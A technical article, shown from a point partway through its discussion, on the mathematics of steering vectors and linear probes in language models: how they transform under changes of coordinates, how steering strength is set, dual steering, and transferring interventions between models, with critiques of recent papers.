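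Ordinary principal components have the same problem, since rescaling a coordinate can change which direction has the most variance. A component's sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to choose it, for example by comparing the component with the difference in means.

#### Vectors that steer the wrong way

A difference in means measures how activations with and without a concept differ, but later layers may respond to it unexpectedly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied such vectors at the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some vectors detected a concept well, yet adding them suppressed the concept on average across inputs. This result does not depend on the coordinates, because it concerns the effect of adding a displacement.

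The study's measure of detection does depend on the coordinates. It scores each activation by its dot product with the difference in means, which uses a displacement as a linear functional. If both classes in the example are normally distributed, this score ranks a random member of the first class above a random member of the second 92 percent of the time in the original network and 74 percent in the twin. Torop and colleagues analyse downstream heads that reach 85 percent, so this head would qualify in the original but not in the twin. Scoring with the functional Σ⁻¹δ instead gives 98 percent in both.

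The method chooses which vectors' signs to flip based on whether steering raises or lowers such dot products in later heads. The direction of this effect can also reverse in the twin. If steering moves a later head's output by (1, −2) and that head's difference in means is (2, 0), the dot product is 2. In the twin, the movement becomes (−1, −2) and the dot product is −2. The correction still improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments on the networks as released, by between 0.9 and 138 percent.

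### Why probe weights need a covariance

Probe weights are functionals, and the theorem by Yao and colleagues rules out any conversion to nonzero displacements that respects every invertible map in two or more dimensions. We can check it by hand for w = (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate. Suppose a rule f gives f(w) = (a, b). The maps

[1 0; 1 1] and [1 0; 0 2]

both leave the first coordinate alone, so they leave w unchanged, and f(w) must stay unchanged too. The first map sends (a, b) to (a, a + b), which forces a = 0. The second sends (a, b) to (a, 2b), which forces b = 0.

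The result fails in one dimension, where f(w) = 1/w works because only one displacement raises the reading by a given amount. In higher dimensions, many displacements do, and w alone does not determine which to use.

Researchers often choose a metric implicitly by treating a probe's weights as a displacement. Yao and colleagues give the example of Bhalla and colleagues (2024), who added both steering vectors and probe weights to activations and compared the two by cosine. With the identity metric, the comparison is sound under similarity transformations, which can include uniform scaling, but adding the weights is sound only under isometries, which preserve lengths. For example, if an equivalent network doubles its residual stream, a displacement should double, but the weights of an unregularised probe halve, so adding them has a quarter of the intended effect.

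The covariance supplies the missing structure:

(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw) = AΣw

Of all displacements that raise the probe's reading by c, the one with the smallest vᵀΣ⁻¹v is

v = cΣw/(wᵀΣw)

This vector is also the change in activation that a linear regression on the reading predicts when the reading rises by c. For a least-squares probe, Σw is parallel to the difference in means, so the conversion returns the vector we could have computed without a probe. For a logistic regression probe, Σw and the difference in means can point in different directions, but both are displacements.

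The same calculation strengthens a theorem by Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026). *Genesis Steering* proves that a difference in means over a model's own fine-tuning data points along the shortest route, in ordinary distance, to the boundary between the classes. The proof assumes that the density of activations is constant on ellipsoids around the mean, and that the boundary is perpendicular to a principal axis. A shear can break the second assumption, but the proof doesn't need it if we measure distance with Σ⁻¹. When the density is constant on these ellipsoids, activations with wᵀ(x − μ) = s have the average μ + sΣw/(wᵀΣw). The class averages therefore differ by a multiple of Σw, which is the direction of the shortest route under Σ⁻¹ to any boundary on which wᵀx is constant.

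Multiplying by the covariance does not fix a regularised probe. With Σ + I in the fit, Σw is (5, 1) in the original, which should become (6, 1) in the twin, but the twin's researcher gets (6, 2). Very strong regularisation removes most of the problem. The weights are (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, and as λ grows they approach δ/λ, which points along the difference in means in every coordinate system. With λ = 100, the weights in the example point along (102, −1), almost parallel to (2, 0). Some probe weights may therefore steer well because the fit was regularised too heavily to make a good probe.

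### Setting the strength

Suppose another concept at the same site has the class difference v = (0, 2), which becomes (2, 2) in the twin. The next table shows the results of adding v to the activation (5, 4) under six rules for setting the strength. The unedited output is 9.

| Rule | Output, original | Output, twin | Largest family survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add v once, without normalizing | 11 | 11 | affine maps |
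| Add a vector of length 2 along v | 11 | 10.41 | isometries |
| Add half the activation's own length along v | 12.20 | 12.55 | similarities, without a shift |
| Add one standard deviation, measured along v | 10.41 | 10.87 | similarities |
| Add a vector of Mahalanobis length 1 along v | 10.22 | 10.22 | affine maps |
| Increase α until the output rises by 2 | 11 | 11 | affine maps |

The simplest rule is to use the difference in means without rescaling it. In every equivalent network, the edit with α = 1 then moves an activation as far as the two averages are apart. The strength still depends on the examples, since more extreme examples give a longer vector.

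Dividing v by its length discards this information and makes α a distance in the network's own units. Bodin and colleagues do this and test whole-number values of α, up to 12 on harmful requests and 8 on harmless ones. The overall scale of an RMSNorm network's stream can change without affecting its output, so in an equivalent network with a stream twice as large, an α of 8 would act like an α of 4 in the original. Their main measure counts the prompts that switch between refusal and compliance at one or more of the tested values, which depends less on units than a comparison at a single value would.

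Yao and colleagues found that common methods set the length of the steering vector differently. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) equalizes vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer from layer to layer. The earlier activation addition method does not normalize its vectors, so their length depends on the prompts used to produce them. The same coefficient therefore corresponds to different steering strengths in the two methods.

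Xenos and colleagues scale the steering vector to a fraction of each token's activation length. This is a good rule in an RMSNorm stream, where rescaling the coordinates by a common factor changes both lengths equally. It fails where the coordinates can also be shifted, because a shift changes the activation's length but not the steering vector's. A few outlier coordinates can also dominate the activation's length, and then they determine the steering strength for every concept.

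Inference-time intervention, published by Li and colleagues in 2023, multiplies a unit vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Yao and colleagues show that this method survives similarity transformations even when the vector comes from probe weights. But the method edits the outputs of attention heads, where the architecture allows any invertible map, so surviving similarity transformations does not guarantee that it survives every change of coordinates allowed there.

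#### Mahalanobis length

The Mahalanobis length of a displacement v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Like the Mahalanobis distance of a baseline from the mean, it is the same in every equivalent network, because A cancels. Adding v changes a linear functional w of the activation by wᵀv, and the functional's standard deviation over the data is √(wᵀΣw). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio of the change to the standard deviation is at most the Mahalanobis length, with equality when w = Σ⁻¹v. A vector of Mahalanobis length 5 therefore changes some linear functional by five standard deviations, and changes none by more than that.

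In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation is about √4,096 = 64 of these units from the mean. Five units are small by comparison, but a single reading is very rarely five standard deviations from the mean. A researcher who looks only at the activation's total distance from the mean could miss how unusual the steered activation is.

If Σ is computed over two equally common classes together, the length of the difference between their means can never exceed 2, because widening the gap also increases the variance. The length has no upper limit if Σ is the covariance within the classes. For δ = (2, 0), the length is 1.63 with the overall covariance and 2.83 with the within-class covariance.

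With little data, the inverse covariance becomes unreliable, and a small component of v along a direction of almost no variance can dominate the length. A common remedy is to keep only the leading principal components. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this to flag responses that break an organization's rules. It fits the covariance to fewer than 100 compliant examples per category, keeps 15 components, and measures the distance from the mean. The best model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) of 86.0 percent. But this distance would not fully limit steering, because any displacement outside the 15 components has length zero, however large it is, and which directions those are depends on the coordinates.

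#### Calibrating by the output

The remaining rule sets α by its effect on the output instead of by the activations, for example as the smallest value that moves the output distribution by a fixed KL divergence on a set of reference prompts. Equivalent networks have the same outputs, so if both researchers have the right direction, they arrive at the same edit. This holds even if the vector's length is arbitrary. In the example, raising the output by 2 takes 2 units of the unit vector in the original and 2.83 in the twin, and both edits are the same. The rule cannot correct a wrong direction, such as that of raw probe weights.

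Calibration makes results comparable across layers and models, but a researcher who raises α until a refusal score reaches a target can't then report that score as evidence that the vector works. It is better to choose an α that produces a fixed change on unrelated prompts and measure the effect on the concept separately, or one that produces a fixed effect on the concept and measure the side effects.

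#### Rotating, or keeping the length

Some methods rescale the steered activation to its original length, on the reasoning that unusual lengths harm the text. This needs both a metric and an origin. Adding δ = (2, 0) to (5, 4) gives (7, 4), and rescaling that to the original length gives (5.56, 3.18) and an output of 8.74. In the twin, the same steps give an output of 9.02. The unedited output is 9, so the researchers would disagree about whether the concept raises or lowers the output. But plain addition gives 11 in both networks, and keeping the Mahalanobis distance from the mean gives 8.46 in both.

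In an RMSNorm stream the rescaling is legitimate, but it doesn't affect the input the next layer receives, because that layer normalizes the activation first. It does change how large the later layers' additions are relative to the edited activation.

Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a fixed plane. This again requires a metric to define angles, and the rotation also needs a centre. After the twin's shear, a quarter turn becomes [1 −2; 1 −1], which does not preserve lengths, so a search limited to rotations would miss it. In a comparison by Xenos and colleagues, Angular Steering had little effect on Gemma-2-9B's emotion score, which was 27.2, against 23.2 without steering and 78.9 with the difference in means. The choice of coordinates cannot explain this weak result, since rotations are safe in the residual stream. However, Xenos and colleagues developed a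 competing method.

### Dual steering

If a probe is all we have, the covariance of the activations is one way to turn it into a displacement. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues use the model's output distribution instead. Their method applies to the final activation x. With γ(y) for the token vectors and p_x for the model's distribution over tokens, as before, let

φ(x) = Σ_y p_x(y)γ(y)

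be the average token vector under the model's predictions. Token vectors are functionals on activations, so φ(x) has the same type as the probe weights w, and the two can be added. Dual steering looks for the activation x_s with

φ(x_s) = φ(x) + sw

where s is the strength. Under x′ = Ax, both sides change by A⁻ᵀ, so the solution in the twin is Ax_s.

A three-token model shows the difference from plain addition. The token vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (2, 0) for "mother" and (0, 2) for "friend". We start from x = (0, 0), where each token has probability one third. The functional w = (1, 0) is a perfect probe for gender, since the log-odds of "mother" over "father" are 2x₁. To make "mother" nine times as likely as "father", we need x₁ = 1.10.

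Plain addition moves x to (1.10, 0), and the probability of "friend" drops from 33 to 9 percent. Dual steering adds a multiple of (1, 0) to φ, which leaves φ's second coordinate unchanged. That coordinate is twice the probability of "friend", so "friend" stays at 33 percent, while "mother" rises to 60 and "father" falls to 7. The resulting activation is (1.10, 0.80), so dual steering has also changed the second coordinate of x, which does not affect the probe's output. In a second model with the same probabilities and x′ = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the probe is (1, −1). Adding this probe to x′ until the odds reach their target leaves "friend" at 3 percent instead of 9, whereas dual steering again gives 33.

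The theorem behind the method says that, of all activations with a given probe reading wᵀx = c, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original. To see why, write ψ(x) for the logarithm of the softmax's normalizing sum, whose gradient is φ(x). The divergence from the starting point x₀ is

KL(p_x₀ ‖ p_x) = ψ(x) − ψ(x₀) − φ(x₀)ᵀ(x − x₀)

and its gradient is φ(x) − φ(x₀). At the minimum on the plane wᵀx = c, the gradient must be a multiple of w.

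The second half of the theorem concerns side effects. Suppose tokens either form pairs that differ only in the concept, like "father" and "mother", or have nothing to do with it, like "friend". If the concept's probability is also independent of which pair is involved, the divergence splits into two parts:

(probability of all pairs at x₀) × KL(concept) + KL(everything else)

If the probe is perfect, the first part is the same everywhere on the plane, so minimizing the total also minimizes the change to everything else. This argument fails for the reverse divergence, KL(p_x ‖ p_x₀), which weights the first part by the pairs' probability after steering. Minimizing it can therefore move some probability to unrelated tokens.

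#### Dual steering in practice

An exact solution may not exist, because φ(x) is an average of token vectors and cannot leave the region they span. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps Δx that solve

(Cov[γ | x] + αI)Δx ∝ w

with α = 0.005. The identity term, which brings the coordinates back in, matters when the model is nearly certain. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, the covariance contains no variation from male to female, so the method first moves toward a more even distribution, in which the concept can vary. The method also gives every step the same ordinary length, but this is harmless if the steps are small, since it changes only the speed along the path.

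They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with activations from 10,000 web texts and more than 300 token pairs, for concepts such as turning a verb into its past tense or an English word into French. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, on concepts such as changing dog to cat. They steered until the target concept reached a probability of 0.9999. They made comparisons at equal concept probability, a form of output calibration, and measured the total probability of the pairs, the divergence of everything else, and changes in the ranking of unrelated tokens.

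Dual steering did better on all three measures for directions computed as differences in φ. For ordinary differences in mean activations, plain addition also kept the divergence low for several concepts, though it disturbed the rankings more. These results fit the distinction between displacements and functionals. A difference in mean activations is a displacement, so it is correct to add it to an activation, but adding a difference in φ is a mistake because it is a functional.

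The probes were imperfect. Steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same probe reading, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The method also covers only the final layer, whereas most steering is done in middle layers.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even within a single network, many different steering vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. If Jn = 0, then adding v and adding v + n change the outputs equally, at least for small strengths. In the example, J = (1, 1), so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all raise the output by 2. The twin has the same ambiguity, because its derivative matrix is JA⁻¹ and JA⁻¹(An) = Jn = 0. The ambiguity therefore does not come from the choice of coordinates.

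*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a 2026 preprint by Venkatesh and Kurapath, argues that such inert directions are so common in language models that we can't tell what a vector represents from its effect. The experiments used the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, v was the average difference over 50 pairs of prompts. On 100 new prompts, the main test added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and compared the trait scores of the resulting texts with those under v alone.

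The preprint uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counts anything below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. With 50 vectors per trait, seven of the ten averages were below 0.2 and the highest was 0.29. Vectors from a principal component analysis gave d values up to 0.25, although their cosines with v ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

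#### Small effects and equivalence

A small d is weak evidence that two interventions are equivalent. With 100 independent scores on each side, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.28 in both directions, so a measured d of 0.1 is compatible with a true d of 0.3. Pairing the scores by prompt could narrow the interval. Showing equivalence requires the whole interval to lie within limits set in advance. In another test, some values of d reached about 0.7, which the preprint attributes to noisier classifiers for those traits. But d divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would lower it for the same difference in averages.

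It also matters whether v changes the model's behaviour, because two vectors that both fail to steer will look equivalent. The preprint says its vectors reliably shift behaviour, and its plots include a steering strength of zero, but no table gives an effect size for v relative to no steering.

One of the preprint's own results suggests that either v barely affects sentiment in Llama or the part of the principal component perpendicular to v matters. The principal component had a cosine of −0.54 with v, and the effects of the two differed by d = 0.19. If the perpendicular part were inert, the principal component would push sentiment the opposite way from v, so the gap between their effects would be larger than the effect of v alone. The effect of v would then be less than 0.19 standard deviations, which the preprint counts as negligible.

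The raw logits suggest that perpendicular vectors do matter. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed the logits 85 to 105 percent as much as steering with v did. In Llama the figure was 54 to 84 percent, whereas an inert direction would have changed the logits of either model very little.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. We would expect this even if no directions were inert. Replacing v removes its effect a and adds a random effect b. If the two effects are unrelated, the total change is about √(a² + b²), while adding a vector contributes only b. For formality in Llama, a is 119 and b is 64, which predicts a change of 135 from replacing v, close to the measured 137.

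The preprint counts a direction as inert if the activations hardly vary along it over 200 prompts, and finds 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would count at least 95 percent of Llama's dimensions as inert whatever the model computes. Later layers may also respond strongly to steering along a direction in which these activations hardly vary. The preprint acknowledges that it did not compare these directions with the null space of J.

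#### Perpendicular does not mean inert

In the original example network, the direction perpendicular to δ = (2, 0) is (0, 1), and adding it raises the output as much as adding (1, 0) does; the inert direction is (1, −1). In the twin, the output depends only on the first coordinate, so the perpendicular direction (0, 1) is inert. The same test would therefore find an ambiguity along the perpendicular direction in one network but not the other.

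This could not happen in the residual streams of Llama and Qwen, where the allowed coordinate changes preserve angles. Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular to v adds little there, because almost any random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. The experiment in effect tests random perturbations, and their size matters more than their angle. They had length 1 in the main test, and the preprint does not mention normalizing v, so they may have been small compared with v.

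To test this directly, an experimenter would first confirm that v and −v move the trait in opposite directions. They would then use J to find inert directions, meaning vectors n for which Jn is close to zero on many prompts, add these at the same Mahalanobis length as v, and compare the full output distributions.

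## Carrying an intervention from one model to another

The change of coordinates between a network and a rewritten copy of it is known, but a researcher has to estimate the one between two separately trained models. The researcher can then use the estimated map to transfer a steering vector, a probe or an erasure from the first model to the second. Checking whether it still works there is a practical test of the transformation laws.

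### The procedure

1. Choose a site in each model, run both models on the same few thousand texts, and record the pairs of activations. If the models split text into different tokens, pair them at the last token of each text.
2. Fit x_B ≈ Mx_A + t by regression, using texts unrelated to the concept so that the map cannot learn it. Measure the fit on texts held back from the regression.
3. Move each ingredient by its own law.
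4. Run the edited second model. Compare the effect with that of the same intervention fitted in the second model directly, and with that of a random vector with equal side effects.

The table applies the third step to the seven-intervention example, where the map is exact, with M = A = [1 1; 0 1] and t = (1, −3). In the third column, N is the matrix of a second regression, which predicts the first model's activations from the second's.

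| Object | Exact map | Fitted maps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement v | Av | Mv | (0, 2) → (2, 2) |
| Functional w | A⁻ᵀw | Nᵀw | (2, −1) → (2, −3) |
| Baseline b | Ab + t | Mb + t | (3, 2) → (6, −1) |
| Projection P = I − uwᵀ/(wᵀu) | APA⁻¹ | I − (Mu)(Nᵀw)ᵀ/(wᵀNMu) | u: (2, 0) → (2, 0), w as above |

The second regression is necessary because a map between models of different widths has no inverse. If x_A ≈ Nx_B + s, then

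wᵀx_A ≈ (Nᵀw)ᵀx_B + wᵀs

so the probe becomes Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, move displacements and probes by these two rules. With ordinary least squares, Nᵀw is also what we would get by regressing the first model's probe readings directly on the second model's activations.

Even when M is square and invertible, its inverse can be a poor choice for carrying a probe across. Suppose both models have two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and each coordinate correlates only with its counterpart in the other model, the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. Both regressions then give the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Nᵀ maps the probe (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.1). The inverse transpose of M maps it to about (1.11, 10), so the probe's output depends almost entirely on the weakly correlated second coordinate.

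Carrying a projection over by replacing APA⁻¹ with MPN would pass every activation of a wide model through a narrower one, deleting whatever the narrower one does not represent. Moving u and w separately avoids this, because the edit then changes the activation only along Mu. The denominator also has to change from wᵀu to wᵀNMu. If u and w both lie along the first coordinate in the example above, wᵀNMu is 0.81 times wᵀu, so keeping the old denominator would remove only 81 percent of the component.

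*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) moves safety directions between image generators and compares three maps that differ in flexibility: a Procrustes map (the best-fitting rotation or reflection), ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and a small neural network. No single matrix can carry a displacement v through the neural network T, because the result, T(x + v) − T(x), depends on the starting point x.

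### When the true map is known

Sweeney's test of the sentiment adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B also shows that a nearly correct map can remove the adapter's benefit. With the right reordering but no sign flips, accuracy was 0.523 instead of 0.944. That is no better than the model without an adapter, and worse than copying the adapter unchanged. In TinyLlama, accuracy was 0.740 without the adapter and 0.950 with it. The correct map preserved the full 0.950, while the map without sign flips gave 0.795.

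The algebra explains why signs matter so much. If sⱼ is the sign of coordinate j, the cosine between the correctly moved vector and the one moved without signs is

Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ² / Σⱼ vⱼ²

If a steering vector is transferred without its sign changes, every entry has the right size and position, but some have the wrong sign. When the sign changes are random, the cosine similarity between the transferred vector and the correct one averages zero, and it stays close to zero if the vector is spread over many coordinates. The transferred vector then points in an unrelated direction. With the signs included, Sweeney's TinyLlama steering vectors kept their effects.

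The map can also be recovered from activations alone. Pairing each coordinate with the one it correlates with most strongly, positively or negatively, recovered the whole map in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Using only positive correlations recovered about half of it, because a flipped coordinate correlates negatively with its true partner. In TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough to recover the map.

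These tests cannot distinguish the law for displacements from the law for functionals, because a signed permutation is orthogonal, so A⁻ᵀ = A and both laws give the same vector. The laws differ under a shear. In the example, v = (0, 2) has the same effect in both networks if we transform it as a displacement, but if we transform it as a functional, it stays (0, 2) and has no effect on the twin's output.

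### Models with the same architecture

Training does not always preserve a model's coordinates. Sweeney found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which continues the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept 96.2 percent of its coordinates in place. Copying a sentiment vector unchanged between the two models worked about as well as mapping it with a fitted rotation. The rotation gave a larger effect than copying in one direction of transfer (1.342 against 1.176) and a smaller effect in the other (0.794 against 0.938).

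Copying an intervention unchanged fails between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs. Using one model's activations unchanged to predict the other's gave an R² of −0.971 on held-out data, much worse than always predicting the average. The best reordering of coordinates with sign flips reached −0.722, a rotation 0.146, and ridge regression 0.467. The architecture's symmetries don't seem to provide an exact map between these two models.

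In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that the residual streams of nine copies of Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds, differ mainly by a random rotation. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the others. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Applying a rotation fitted to a single batch of activations raised the average to between 0.85 and 0.99.

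Those high scores do not show that individual features carried over. In a smaller companion model, a two-layer transformer trained on bracket sequences, the autoencoder reconstructed Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance (0.94 to 0.98) almost as well as rotated activations (0.976 to 0.990). A more direct test compares when each feature is active in two copies of Pythia. The average correlation rose from at most 0.075 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so much of the disagreement remained.

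The evidence that the rotation is random is also inconclusive. McCann found that the fitted matrices are on average 31.99 from the identity, compared with 32.00 for random rotations, and that their eigenvalues match those of random rotations. Cyclically shifting all 512 coordinates by one place would pass both tests, since this shift is also 32 from the identity and has evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann separately rules out a simple reordering, but these two tests don't rule out many other structured rotations.

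Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Even without applying any rotation, the directions that the autoencoders use to rebuild activations at intermediate layers had best-match cosines averaging 0.91 to 0.93 between copies. Random directions in 512 dimensions would rarely have a best match above about 0.2, even among several thousand candidates. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and many of those hardly moved during training. Training them from different starting points would test this.

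#### What happened to the steering vectors

McCann applied the steering vectors to the other copies unchanged, without rotating them. In the bracket model, whose copies shared frozen input and output weights, there were three outcomes:

- A vector for nesting depth transferred cleanly, with an effect 1.02 times the original at one strength.
- A vector for suppressing the "invalid sequence" signal transferred partly, needing about four times the strength.
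- A vector for closing brackets disrupted the other copies more than its own, by a factor of 8.43 at one strength.

McCann calls the third outcome "inverted". In Pythia, whose copies shared no weights, all three vectors tested (for sentiment, names and the size of numbers) had this outcome. They changed the other copies' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the copy they came from. The name is misleading, because McCann measured the effect in Pythia as a KL divergence, which has no sign. A vector could produce a large divergence by disrupting the model without steering it either way. The experiment shows that transferring a vector's entries unchanged fails. McCann did not test the prediction that rotating the vectors first would restore their effect in Pythia.

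### Different language models

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used affine maps to transfer probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. A probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate in Pythia-160m as one trained on Pythia-160m, and steering vectors for changing the language of a response worked when moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The success rates for probes and steering vectors cannot be compared because they were transferred between different pairs of models.

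Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 12,800 neutral texts to fit maps in both directions between each pair of models. They then used the maps to move probes and difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness and sentiment, which gave twelve combinations of source, target and concept. They scaled each steering vector so that it changed next-word predictions on neutral text by a fixed KL divergence.

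The moved probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The moved steering vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance.

Some of this gap comes from the measurement. The target probes scored close to perfect, which compresses the differences between them. On a scale that corrects for this, the moved probes kept 65 to 79 percent, still ahead of steering in nine combinations. The maps were also less accurate on texts about the concepts, where they explained 13 to 47 percent of the variance, compared with 48 to 70 percent on neutral texts. As controls, Sadeghi and Becker swapped the two laws and tried an orthogonal map, for which the laws agree. They report that each kind of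 object transfers well only under its own law.

#### Two ways to use the wrong law

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which steers large models with vectors from small ones, writes the moved vector as Av + p, where p is the offset of the affine map. But a steering vector is a displacement, so the offset should cancel. In the example, including it turns v = (0, 2) into (3, −1) instead of (2, 2), which raises the twin's output by 3 instead of 2. The moved versions of v and −v should also add up to zero, but with the offset they add up to 2p. If the activations are centred before the fit, p is zero and the formula is correct.

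The second problem is that steering vectors and output token vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between two models' output token vectors and uses it to move steering vectors. Output token vectors are functionals, so the map estimates A⁻ᵀ, but steering vectors transform by A. Even so, steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models steered the 8-billion-parameter model with similar trends in most cases. This could happen if the models' coordinates differ by roughly a rotation and a common scale, because A and A⁻ᵀ then give nearly the same direction.

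#### How close are models to a rotation?

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used functionals to test whether a rotation can transfer steering vectors from one model to another. Each word's functional was the gradient of its output score with respect to an earlier layer's activation, averaged over many contexts. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models' gradients for 6,000 words, then steered the second model with the first model's rotated gradients for 300 other words. Across language models, the rotation achieved 92 percent of the steering effect of a linear map fitted by ridge regression. The method also worked on models that process images. The difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog", taken from a text-only Llama model, made a vision-language model answer "elephant" when shown a dog.

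These results are for gradients, and using a gradient as a steering vector relies on the identity metric. They do not show that differences in mean activations would transfer equally well, because a map can be close to a rotation on the span of one set of vectors but not elsewhere.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) seems to contradict them. In 20 pairings of language models, ridge maps predicted activations reasonably well, while rotations alone did worse than a baseline with shuffled pairs. Interventions through the ridge maps had an effect in every pairing. The two findings are compatible if the models differ in scale. Suppose the second model's activations are the first's, rotated and divided by 10. A pure rotation then predicts values ten times too large, with an R² of −80, but gets the direction of every steering vector exactly right. Real differences in scale can be much larger.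 Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

### Finding the cause of a failed transfer

A moved vector may have no effect because the concept cannot be steered at that layer of the second model. If a vector computed directly at that layer also has no effect, the transfer is not the cause. If the model's own vector works and the moved one does not, there are three likely causes: the two models' activations are not related by an affine map, the map is badly fitted in the directions that matter, or the vector was transformed by the wrong rule.

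Overall fit is a poor test for the second cause. Suppose the true map is the identity, the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the ridge penalty is equivalent to adding 1 to each variance. The fitted map multiplies the first coordinate by 100/101 and the second by 0.01/1.01. Its R² is 0.9998, but it maps the displacement (1, 1) to about (0.99, 0.01), removing almost all of the second component. If the penalty is too weak and there are too few texts, noise can inflate that component instead.

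A better test therefore measures the fit along the object being moved. For a probe, the test compares its readings in the first model with the moved probe's readings in the second, on the same held-out texts. For a difference-in-means vector, it compares Mδ_A with the difference computed in the second model from the same examples. Refitting with more texts and different penalties then separates the first two causes, because it should improve a badly fitted direction but not remove a mismatch between the models. If a nonlinear map predicts held-out activations much better, the models share information that no affine map can carry.

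An experimenter can isolate the third cause by constructing a twin of the model whose activations differ by a known matrix A. The residual stream's architecture doesn't allow a shear, but code can introduce one by multiplying the recorded activations by A, applying the transformed edit, and multiplying by A⁻¹ before the network continues. The two models are then exactly related, so with enough data and a negligible penalty, any substantial failure comes from the law or the code.

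A quicker check is whether wᵀv stays the same after the move. In the example, w = (2, −1) and v = (0, 2) give −2, and so do the correctly moved vectors (2, −3) and (2, 2). Moving both as displacements gives (1, −1) and (2, 2), whose product is 0.

| Check | No affine relation | Badly fitted direction | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall fit on held-out texts | usually low | can be high | can be high |
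| Fit along the object, measured with the right law | low | low | high |
| More texts or another penalty | little change | improves | little change |
| Twin with a known shear | passes | passes once the fit is good | fails |

Shuffling the activation pairs before fitting the map gives a baseline for all of these comparisons. When Sweeney did this, about half the fitted signs came out negative by chance, so many sign flips in a fit are not in themselves evidence that the flips are real. If a shuffled map steered as well as the real one, that would mean the second model responds to almost any change of that size to its activations.
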